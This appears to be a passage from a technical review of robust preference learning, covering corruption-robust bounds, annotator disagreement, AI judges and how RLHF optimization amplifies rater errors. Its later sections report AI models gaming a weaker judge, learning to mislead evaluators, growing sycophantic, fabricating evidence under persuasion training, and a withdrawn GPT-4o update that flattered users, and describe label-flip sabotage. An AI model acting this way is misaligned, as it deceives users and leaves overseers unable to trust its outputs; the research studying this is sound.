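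Ni and Lai study such a system. In each round, the system acts once and an overseer compares the result with a fixed reference. The aim is to do well on the worst attempts, so they measure performance by the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.1, only the worst tenth counts, and with α = 1 this is the ordinary average.

Before each label arrives, the learner calculates how uncertain it is about that comparison, written u, and gives the label a weight of

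w = min(1, χ/u)

where χ is a threshold set in advance. A single false label does most damage where the learner knows least, and this rule ensures that none can shift the estimate by more than χ on the learner's scale of uncertainty. C false labels can shift it by at most χ·C, so the learner widens its set of possible rewards by that much. Because it fixes the weight before seeing the label, the adversary can't influence the weight by flipping that label. Honest labels about unfamiliar behavior also lose weight, which slows learning.

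Leaving out shared factors, logarithms and smaller terms, the total regret over K rounds is at most of the order of

√(K/α) + C/α

With α = 1, this is √K + C. Over a million rounds, √K is 1,000, so C is the larger term once more than 1,000 labels (0.1%) are false. If 1% are false, C is 10,000, ten times √K.

Dividing by K gives the average regret per round, 1/√K + C/K. The first term shrinks as K grows, while the second stays equal to the share of false labels. A learner that is more concerned with bad outcomes is more sensitive to corruption. With α = 0.1, the two terms are equal at about 316 false labels, or 0.03% of the labels.

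A better algorithm couldn't remove the term proportional to C, as researchers have proved for bandits, which are decision problems with a single step. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives an algorithm whose regret from corruption matches a known lower bound proportional to C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) proves a similar lower bound for a broader class of problems, where each unit of corruption can add more regret when success is rare.

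Ni and Lai simulated a task with nine options and 6,000 rounds, set α to 0.2 and allowed 20 false labels. Under four attacks, their method had an average total regret of about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that accounted for corruption but weighted all labels equally.

A third method did not account for corruption, and sometimes had lower regret than the robust ones. It kept a smaller set of possible rewards, but with 80 false labels, 1.3% of the total, the true reward fell outside that set at some point in every trial. The robust methods kept the true reward in their sets throughout. A designer who wants the guarantee may therefore have to accept higher regret even when the unprotected method would have done well. The guarantee also requires a correct upper limit on C, which the designer can't determine from the labels.

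### Small errors in many labels

Like a count of corrupt states, a count of false labels exaggerates a mild, widespread bias. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, limit the total size of the errors instead. They compare the probability that a source prefers an answer with the probability that an ideal overseer would, and add up the differences over all rounds. This total may not exceed ω for any source. With M sources labeling every comparison, they prove that the regret is at most of the order of

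√(K/M) + ω

and that no algorithm can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. With K = 10,000 and ω = 200, one source gives 100 + 200 and 25 sources give 20 + 200. Extra sources reduce the noise but do nothing about ω, because in the worst case they all lean the same way.

They also give an example in which a learner that pools the labels and ignores the errors has regret that grows as ω·√K. With ω = 10 and K = 10,000, that is 1,000. With one source, a learner that allows for the errors has a regret bound of about 110.

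A bias toward long answers that shifts every preference by 0.05 uses up 500 of this budget in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in 20,000. The bound on average regret therefore never falls below about 0.05. That may be acceptable for a mild bias, but regret here means a lower probability of beating a reference policy, so it can be small despite a rare, very serious mistake.

### Trimming in direct preference optimization

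Most developers who use DPO train on a fixed dataset. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that at most K of the dataset's N labels are false. For each comparison, they calculate the most that a false label could shift training. One version of their method removes the K comparisons with the largest possible shifts, and a softer version gives them less weight. Neither version is designed to identify which labels are false.

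Trimming leaves two sources of error: it removes some honest comparisons, which changes what the model learns, and it may miss some false labels. Yang and colleagues bound the sum of the two errors, but their general bound is never smaller than the worst-case effect of the same false labels on ordinary DPO. At worst, removing an influential comparison does as much damage as flipping its label. Trimming helps when the remaining comparisons carry the same information as the ones it removes, which depends on the dataset.

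Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. They call this a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured the KL divergence of each policy from one trained on clean labels, so lower is better. Under one attack, ordinary DPO scored 0.155, soft trimming 0.064 and full trimming 0.018. Trimming helped less against another attack, which aimed to move the model toward a chosen policy. Training with a penalty for moving far from the starting parameters scored 0.130 against that attack, and adding trimming lowered this to 0.118.

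These policies were simple models built on fixed text features, not full language models. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards useful data. In tests with fewer false labels, the defense could do more harm than the attack.

### Distributionally robust training

Distributionally robust training guards against the whole dataset coming from the wrong distribution. It minimizes the loss under the worst distribution within some distance of the dataset. That distribution gives extra weight to the comparisons that the model fits badly, the same ones that a trimmed likelihood would drop. The extra weight helps the model learn from those comparisons if they are rare but honest, but it makes the damage worse if they are false.

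Kim and colleagues object that such training is often too cautious. The worst distribution may put a lot of weight on prompts and answers that almost never occur, so preparing for it makes the model worse on ordinary ones. They argue that developers control where prompts and answers come from and can reduce uncertainty about them by collecting more, whereas disagreement and inconsistency among raters persist. Their own method therefore varies only the preferences.

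The result is equivalent to ordinary DPO plus a confidence penalty that is strongest where raters are divided. With the robustness setting ρ at 0.04, an even split could be off by 0.1 in either direction, but a 99% majority by only 0.02. The model therefore becomes less confident on disputed questions and stays confident where raters agree.

The objection is fair if people will use the system on prompts much like those in training. If their prompts will be very different, the wider method protects against a risk that the narrower one ignores. The narrower method also gives little protection when nearly all raters make the same mistake, because it treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. A limit on the number of false labels allows for the possibility that even a unanimous label is wrong.

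## What studies of annotators show about their errors

Guarantees against corrupted labels depend on a limit on how many labels are false, and designers can't work out that limit from the labels alone. They need evidence about how often real annotators err and whether their errors tend to be in the same direction.

### How often annotators agree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets previously released only with pooled labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores gives the preference. Annotators favored different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even though these counts leave out pairs on which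 nobody had more than a slight preference.

Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. Zhang and colleagues used a version that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, and found low values for both MultiPref (0.268) and HelpSteer2 (0.389).

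An agreement rate can't be converted into an error rate without a model of the overseers. If each rater independently picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, two raters agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. But if nobody makes mistakes, and 80% of people firmly prefer one answer and 20% the other, two people chosen at random also agree 68% of the time.

High agreement among annotators doesn't prove that their labels are right. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who sorted television programs by how violent they were. Their detailed rules produced high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

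### Estimates of label noise

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a tool called Cleanlab to directly estimate the share of wrong labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
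| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab's basic method trains a classifier on part of the data, uses it to predict the remaining labels, and flags a label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one. A flag therefore means a label doesn't fit the pattern of the other labels. The label may be a misclick or the honest view of a minority, or the classifier may be wrong. If nearly all raters share a bias, the classifier learns it, and the tool is more likely to flag the few labels without the bias.

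The two highest figures are hard to take literally. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no labels, so a figure near 50% may mean only that the labels are hard to predict. Pan and colleagues also study ratings of single answers, while the raters for HH-RLHF compared two. Which answer a rater preferred depends partly on the other answer, and the input to a classifier that is given one answer at a time doesn't include it.

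Another result on HH-RLHF supports the same conclusion. Half of the dataset's comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a reward model trained on the helpfulness half matched 72.6% of the labels in a test set. If 39% of those labels were random flips, no model could be expected to match more than 61%. For the error rate across the whole dataset to reach 39%, about half the harmlessness labels would have to be wrong. The 61% ceiling applies only to random errors, because a model can learn to reproduce systematic ones.

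### Disagreement as information

To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disagreements from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 more disagreements from each dataset. A disagreement can have several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
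| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters reflect individual preferences rather than error. In one example, the model is asked to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other displays a command line and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so a rater could prefer either without making a mistake.

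That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and their classifications agreed with each other only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. If a rater clicks at random on a pair where one answer has 356 words and the other 53, the resulting disagreement will look like a disagreement about length.

Reward models tend to obscure disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's pooled scores. The average gap between the scores it gave the two answers in a pair was 1.57 points when the annotators agreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

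Kraus and Kroll propose using the task to decide whether disagreement among annotators is noise. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is error. To judge whether a remark is sexist, annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and their disagreement carries information about those. Image classification falls in between. Even on the most subjective tasks, some disagreement comes from fatigue or unclear instructions, so Kraus and Kroll reject the view that every label is equally valid.

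Instructions can also leave annotators to choose between conflicting principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who feels tired and asks for health advice. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to experts and avoid alarming them, but no answer does best on all three. Annotators have to decide which principle matters most, and the label doesn't record what they decided. In two safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

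A forced choice also hides cases where people accept both answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. The prompts covered locally contested subjects, such as whether to date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of them at least two answers had majority support.

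This figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some give coherent local or cultural grounds for an answer that lost the vote.

### What a reward model learns from two groups

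A reward model's input normally includes the prompt and the answers, but not who compared them or which principle that person put first. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. They proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the others. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that raters compare every pair equally often.

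Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it if the answer wins less often. The scores stop changing when each answer's average predicted win rate matches its actual one. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every rival, the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their average win rates.

Suppose 60% of raters belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, and each rater always picks the answer they value more.

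| Answer | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B beats C every time, because both groups prefer it to C. This raises B's average win rate above A's, so the trained reward model ranks B first. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although B wins only 40% of those comparisons. Without C in the dataset, A would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

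Pooling can also harm a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. Ratings on a common numerical scale would avoid this, because a model fitted to them by least squares learns the average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

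The pooled order matches the order of average values if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. This condition describes noise well, but not two groups who want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using comparisons alone can always recover the order of average values.

In the HH-RLHF dataset, the hidden context is whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Reward models trained on this dataset were tested on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response for 3.7% of the prompts, while one trained on both sets of labels preferred it for 25.1%. Combining labels with different aims was enough to cause this increase, even if every rater followed their instructions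 correctly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues address the problem with a reward model that estimates a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. When they ranked answers by the bottom 1% of that range, one version preferred the harmful response for 13.4% of the prompts. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons alone don't fix the scale of a model that gives each answer an average value and a spread (standard deviation). Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. They prove that two more labels per answer are enough to fix the scale, one for whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold and one for a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and values follow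 a bell curve. If an answer exceeds the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one half the time, its average value and its spread are both 1. The scale matters when a system has to decide whether an answer is good enough to give at all, but it doesn't affect which answers look most disputed relative to the rest.

### Errors that many raters share

Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree about how long an answer should be, but also cite earlier research showing that raters on the whole favor longer answers. Research cited by Kaufmann and colleagues shows that people also tend to prefer assertive answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing human preference data, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. If the user is mistaken, that preference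 rewards false answers.

Raters may also lean toward what an AI system has already told them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments in *Confirmation Bias*. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but the people using it were right only 69%. Others who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73%, which isn't clearly different from the model alone.

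Participants in the second experiment had much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and gave a new estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes checking online before giving a final estimate. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the participants also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer.

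This help made no significant difference. Participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it, about as often as if they had copied the model. Their confidence in the model's answers rose after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support.

Someone who weighs reliable evidence correctly should, on average, become less sure of a false answer. The research had some value, since confidence rose more when the model was right. Also, only 12 answers were wrong, all in specialist subjects, and experts thought just 39% of the research questions suggested for them would help a layperson find the truth. Still, the result is evidence of an error that depends on the AI's answer. If most evaluators lean toward a wrong answer from the AI, a majority vote will repeat the mistake.

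### Answers without a settled preference

Some labels may not reflect any stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to identical or very similar material. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% did. For prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of pairs differed by more than 30 points.

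Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One person, for example, gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to an exchange in which the user says "Hello" and the model greets them back. The researchers judged that in 25 of the cases the person had no real preference, and that in another 14 the person had made one up on the spot. All 44 cases were already known to be inconsistent, so these counts don't show that most ratings reflect no real preference.

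In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half, so this kind of inconsistency was biased in one direction and was not ordinary noise. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

On a scale from 0 to 100, random answers average about 50 and pull down the ratings of very harmful prompts, so lower ratings from careless people don't prove that they are more tolerant of harm. Someone who rates everything at 100 looks perfectly consistent but pushes ratings up. A learner that assumes these errors average out to zero will underestimate how harmful people think these prompts are when annotators answer at random, and overestimate it when they rate everything at 100.

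### A hypothesis about tired and distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could also shift annotators' judgments. Some of the workers who compare chatbot answers may also review disturbing material for content moderation. Under strain, they might come to favor answers with strong emotional validation. This is a hypothesis with testable predictions, and the paper has no data showing that it happens.

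A rater's state may act as hidden context for their labels. If good and bad days are independent and balance out, they only add noise. But if a whole workforce is under strain for months, collecting more labels from it won't remove the resulting shift. Even without such a shift, conditions that affect everyone at once make labels less informative. If the errors of 100 raters have a correlation of 0.1, averaging their judgments reduces random error about as much as averaging those of nine independent raters. Public datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier that day, so outsiders can't easily test this idea.

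### Experts judging hard material

Experts should make fewer careless mistakes, but they may still disagree if nobody knows the right answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Before these discussions, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. If all the disagreement were independent noise, each researcher would pick the better proposal 62% of the time.

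Discussion alone didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when researchers were strongly confident in their judgments, agreement was 59% before the discussion and 68% after it. Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly confident preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of the 92 comparisons in the final benchmark. This filtering makes the test clearer but removes close calls, so 77% overstates how well experts agree in general.

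Recordings of the discussions show that in 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. At least some of the disagreement was therefore error that a second reading could fix, but a larger part was not error of this kind. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion.

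### AI judges

AI judges don't get tired, but copies of the same model share its biases, so asking more copies does little to correct them. Even different models can make the same mistakes. Kohli found that nine AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

*TASTE* also tested AI models on its benchmark. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the researchers' preferences, and the others were close to chance. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

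Order effects are common and fairly easy to correct. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of judgment in long tasks, presents each choice in both orders and counts an answer as correct only if the model is right both times. A preference for a certain style is harder to remove. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) notes that AI judges over-credit answers in the style of their own model family, and so uses a judge from a different family than the models being graded.

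They also tested that judge on three small sets with known answers, where its accuracy was 70%, 60% and 65%. They call all three results clearly above chance, but the 60% comes from only 20 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well a quarter of the time.

AI judges may also share tastes that people don't. *TIGER* (2026) collected three AI models' and two PhD holders' preferences between research ideas, and trained a separate reward model on each judge's labels. The reward models trained on AI judges predicted the other AI judges' choices 76% to 91% of the time, but the two people's choices only 46% to 67% of the time. The reward model trained on either person predicted the other's choices 75% of the time. This shows that a panel of AI judges can agree closely and still be a poor guide to what particular people want, though with only two people it doesn't show whose taste is better.

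### Telling noise, bias and sabotage apart

Developers can test whether raters disagree because of noise or a firm difference in values by showing them the same pair again after they have forgotten it. If noise explains why the two groups of raters agreed 68% of the time, each rater will also match their own earlier choice about 68% of the time, whereas if a firm difference in values explains it, they will nearly always repeat that choice.

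| Cause | Same rater, same pair again | Different raters, same pair | Audited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Choice often changes, mostly on close pairs | Disagree about as often as one rater changes their mind | Errors unrelated to features such as length |
| Different values | Choice rarely changes | Disagree along stable lines | Result depends on the auditor's values |
| Shared bias | Choice rarely changes | Mostly agree | Errors favor a feature |
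| Sabotage | Choice changes only if the saboteur wants it to | A few raters stand out, perhaps on few pairs | False labels cluster where they do most damage |

Having a rater label the same items again won't reveal a misunderstanding that the rater applies every time, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "informative", an example from Ghafouri and colleagues. Comparing raters can't detect a bias that they all share. To find a shared bias, developers need audited labels from someone who has more time or information, or who can check an answer key. Suppose raters choose wrongly on 5% of pairs where the longer answer is better, but on 30% of pairs where the shorter one is better. If the quality gaps are similar in both sets, noise alone would produce similar error rates, so the difference points to a bias toward length. Developers can also test for this bias by padding one answer with filler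 and checking whether raters switch to it.

A saboteur who reverses every label is easy to spot because other raters will disagree with them on most pairs, but one who lies selectively is much harder to find. In the earlier example of 100,000 comparisons, 600 false labels on programs with security holes were enough to reverse what the system learned. A random audit of 500 labels would find about three of them, while an audit of 500 from the 800 comparisons that involve security holes would find about 375.

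Even those 375 wouldn't prove sabotage, since honest raters who can't recognize a security hole might produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, developers would need several raters to label the same programs. If the cause is a lack of expertise, most raters with similar training should make the same mistakes. If only a few do, and they judge equally difficult programs well when security isn't involved, sabotage becomes more likely.

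## Whether optimization makes honest errors behave like adversarial ones

Raters misjudge some answers in a consistent direction, and training favors answers they rate highly, whether those answers are good or just overrated. Raters' errors on the trained system's answers can therefore look as if an adversary had chosen them, even though every rater was honest. Raters may also err far more often on these answers than on the ones in the original dataset, so a random audit of that dataset may understate their error rate on the trained system's answers.

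### How selection concentrates errors

Suppose raters judge 999 answers in 1,000 correctly but overrate the other one so much that it beats all the rest. An audit of the starting model's answers would find an error rate of 0.1%. Best-of-N sampling returns an overrated answer whenever one is among the N candidates, which happens 1% of the time with N = 10, about 10% with N = 100, and 63% with N = 1,000.

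Policy optimization has the same effect. The best policy multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(extra reward/τ), where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. If the error adds 5 to the reward and τ is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, so an overrated answer that made up 0.1% of outputs would make up 96%.

Selection does less harm when errors are no larger than real differences in quality. Suppose quality and error vary independently across answers and follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the top-scoring answers' lead comes from quality and half from error. They are overrated but still better than the rest. Selection does serious damage only if some errors are much larger than the differences in quality, or if the overrated answers are bad.

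*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI systems that do safety research. If developers train these systems to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

Training is still more limited than an adversary who could put errors anywhere, because it can exploit only the errors that overseers actually make on answers the model tries. How much this limit helps is an empirical question.

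### Agreement with a user's false belief

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization increases it. Take a prompt that reveals a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Give each answer a weight of exp(r/τ), where r is its learned reward. If m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ that of the correcting ones, optimization changes the share that agree to

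p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Shapira and colleagues also state this as a covariance, which applies to any behavior and not only to sycophancy:

change in the behavior = Cov(A, exp(r/τ)) / average of exp(r/τ)

Here A is 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, and the covariance and average are over the starting model's answers. If the starting model never agrees with false beliefs, the covariance is zero and optimization cannot amplify the behavior.

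When optimization is weak, the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward, but when it is strong, a few extreme scores can determine the direction. Suppose 20% of answers agree with the user. One in ten of these scores 3 and the others score −1, while every correction scores 0. The agreeing answers average −0.6, so comparing averages suggests that optimization will reduce agreement. Under weak optimization (τ = 10) it does, from 20% to 19%. Under strong optimization (τ = 1) agreement rises to 37%, because each agreeing answer that scores 3 has 20 times the weight of a correction.

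The tilt in the reward comes from the labels. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, Shapira and colleagues take the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, weak optimization increases agreement exactly when this average is above zero. Agreement may therefore not increase even if raters prefer it in most pairs. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative.

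To find out how often reward models favor agreement with the user, they took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others.

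This supports the selection argument, but the comparison with an adversary fails on most of the prompts, where the reward favored corrections and optimization made the model more truthful. Even so, a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase. Developers subtract τ·log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever that number is positive. In the example with τ = 1, a penalty of 0.85 brings agreement back to 20%. The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit the detector's errors. They haven't tested the correction in training.

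### Correct labels can also mislead

Training can amplify an unwanted behavior even if raters never prefer it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that mentioned AI, often irrelevantly, or poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

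When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But in 41.21% of the training pairs it ranked, only the winning answer contained the keyword, while in 0.12% only the losing answer did. The figures for human raters were similar, at 36.05% and 1.31%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned to reward the keyword itself, preferring the answer that contained it in 76.9% of new, otherwise similar pairs. After policy optimization, nearly every answer contained the keyword, compared with 19.4% before.

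The labels in this experiment were mostly right about which answer was better, but they didn't record why, so the reward model learned to score answers higher partly for containing the keyword. Hahm and colleagues found the same effect under best-of-N sampling for nine other traits, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and an interest in self-preservation. When they mixed such pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, 5% was enough to amplify the keyword.

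Four reward models from other sources did not favor the keyword, but best-of-N sampling with them amplified it too, because the best available answers contained it. Whether that counts as an error depends on the trait. A stray keyword is acceptable in a much better answer, but sexist propaganda is not, and raters should have marked it down. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the trait equally good, the amplification disappeared.

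The link between quality and bias was built into the model deliberately, and the experiment leaves open whether such links arise in ordinary training. But it does show that the learned reward can be wrong even when few labels are wrong.

### A judge that gets worse without changing

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the harm from optimizing too hard against a learned reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they knew the true reward of every answer. They trained other reward models on the large model's labels and optimized policies against those. The learned reward kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that later research found related problems in direct methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

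A newer experiment shows the selection effect on the judge itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, provided the reward by reading each solution and judging whether the final answer was correct. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

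As training went on, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell steadily. Nobody had changed the judge, so its performance must have fallen because the solutions had changed. Even an accurate error rate measured before training would have been far too low later.

### Whether people are fooled too

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to check it. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, but correctness barely changed. On the story questions, with a reward model trained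 on general human preferences, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. On the programs, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe serious faults in the story experiment. The training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was not given the story at all. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and its reward could depend only on how convincing the argument sounded.

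They repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of exploitation. In another run, they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

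After the correction, the story experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it does suggest when to expect this. Training pushes a policy toward whichever way of raising its reward is easiest to find. Giving correct answers is one way if the reward model can check them against the story. If it can't, the policy can raise its reward only by being more persuasive. The deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe also arises when the overseer can't see enough.

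The programming result is less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, but the reward resembled the student evaluators' own checks. It depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, and the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests and failed harder ones.

Rewarding persuasion directly gives a much clearer result. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to act as the prosecutor in criminal trials taken from the records of London's Old Bailey. Another model acted as a juror, and the reward was how far the juror moved toward conviction. When the juror was initially skeptical, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six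 after 100 training steps.

Logical appeals, misrepresentation and fabrication were all associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish between them. The prosecutor model also didn't need to intend to deceive in order to fabricate evidence. When the researchers asked it whether its fabrications were true, later versions accepted more of the same false claims than earlier versions did. Training had apparently made the model worse at telling evidence from fabrication, which is enough to raise the reward. The set-up is harsher than ordinary RLHF, where raters at least try to reward the truth, and the juror was a model rather than a person.

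### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The same drift appeared in a commercial product after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

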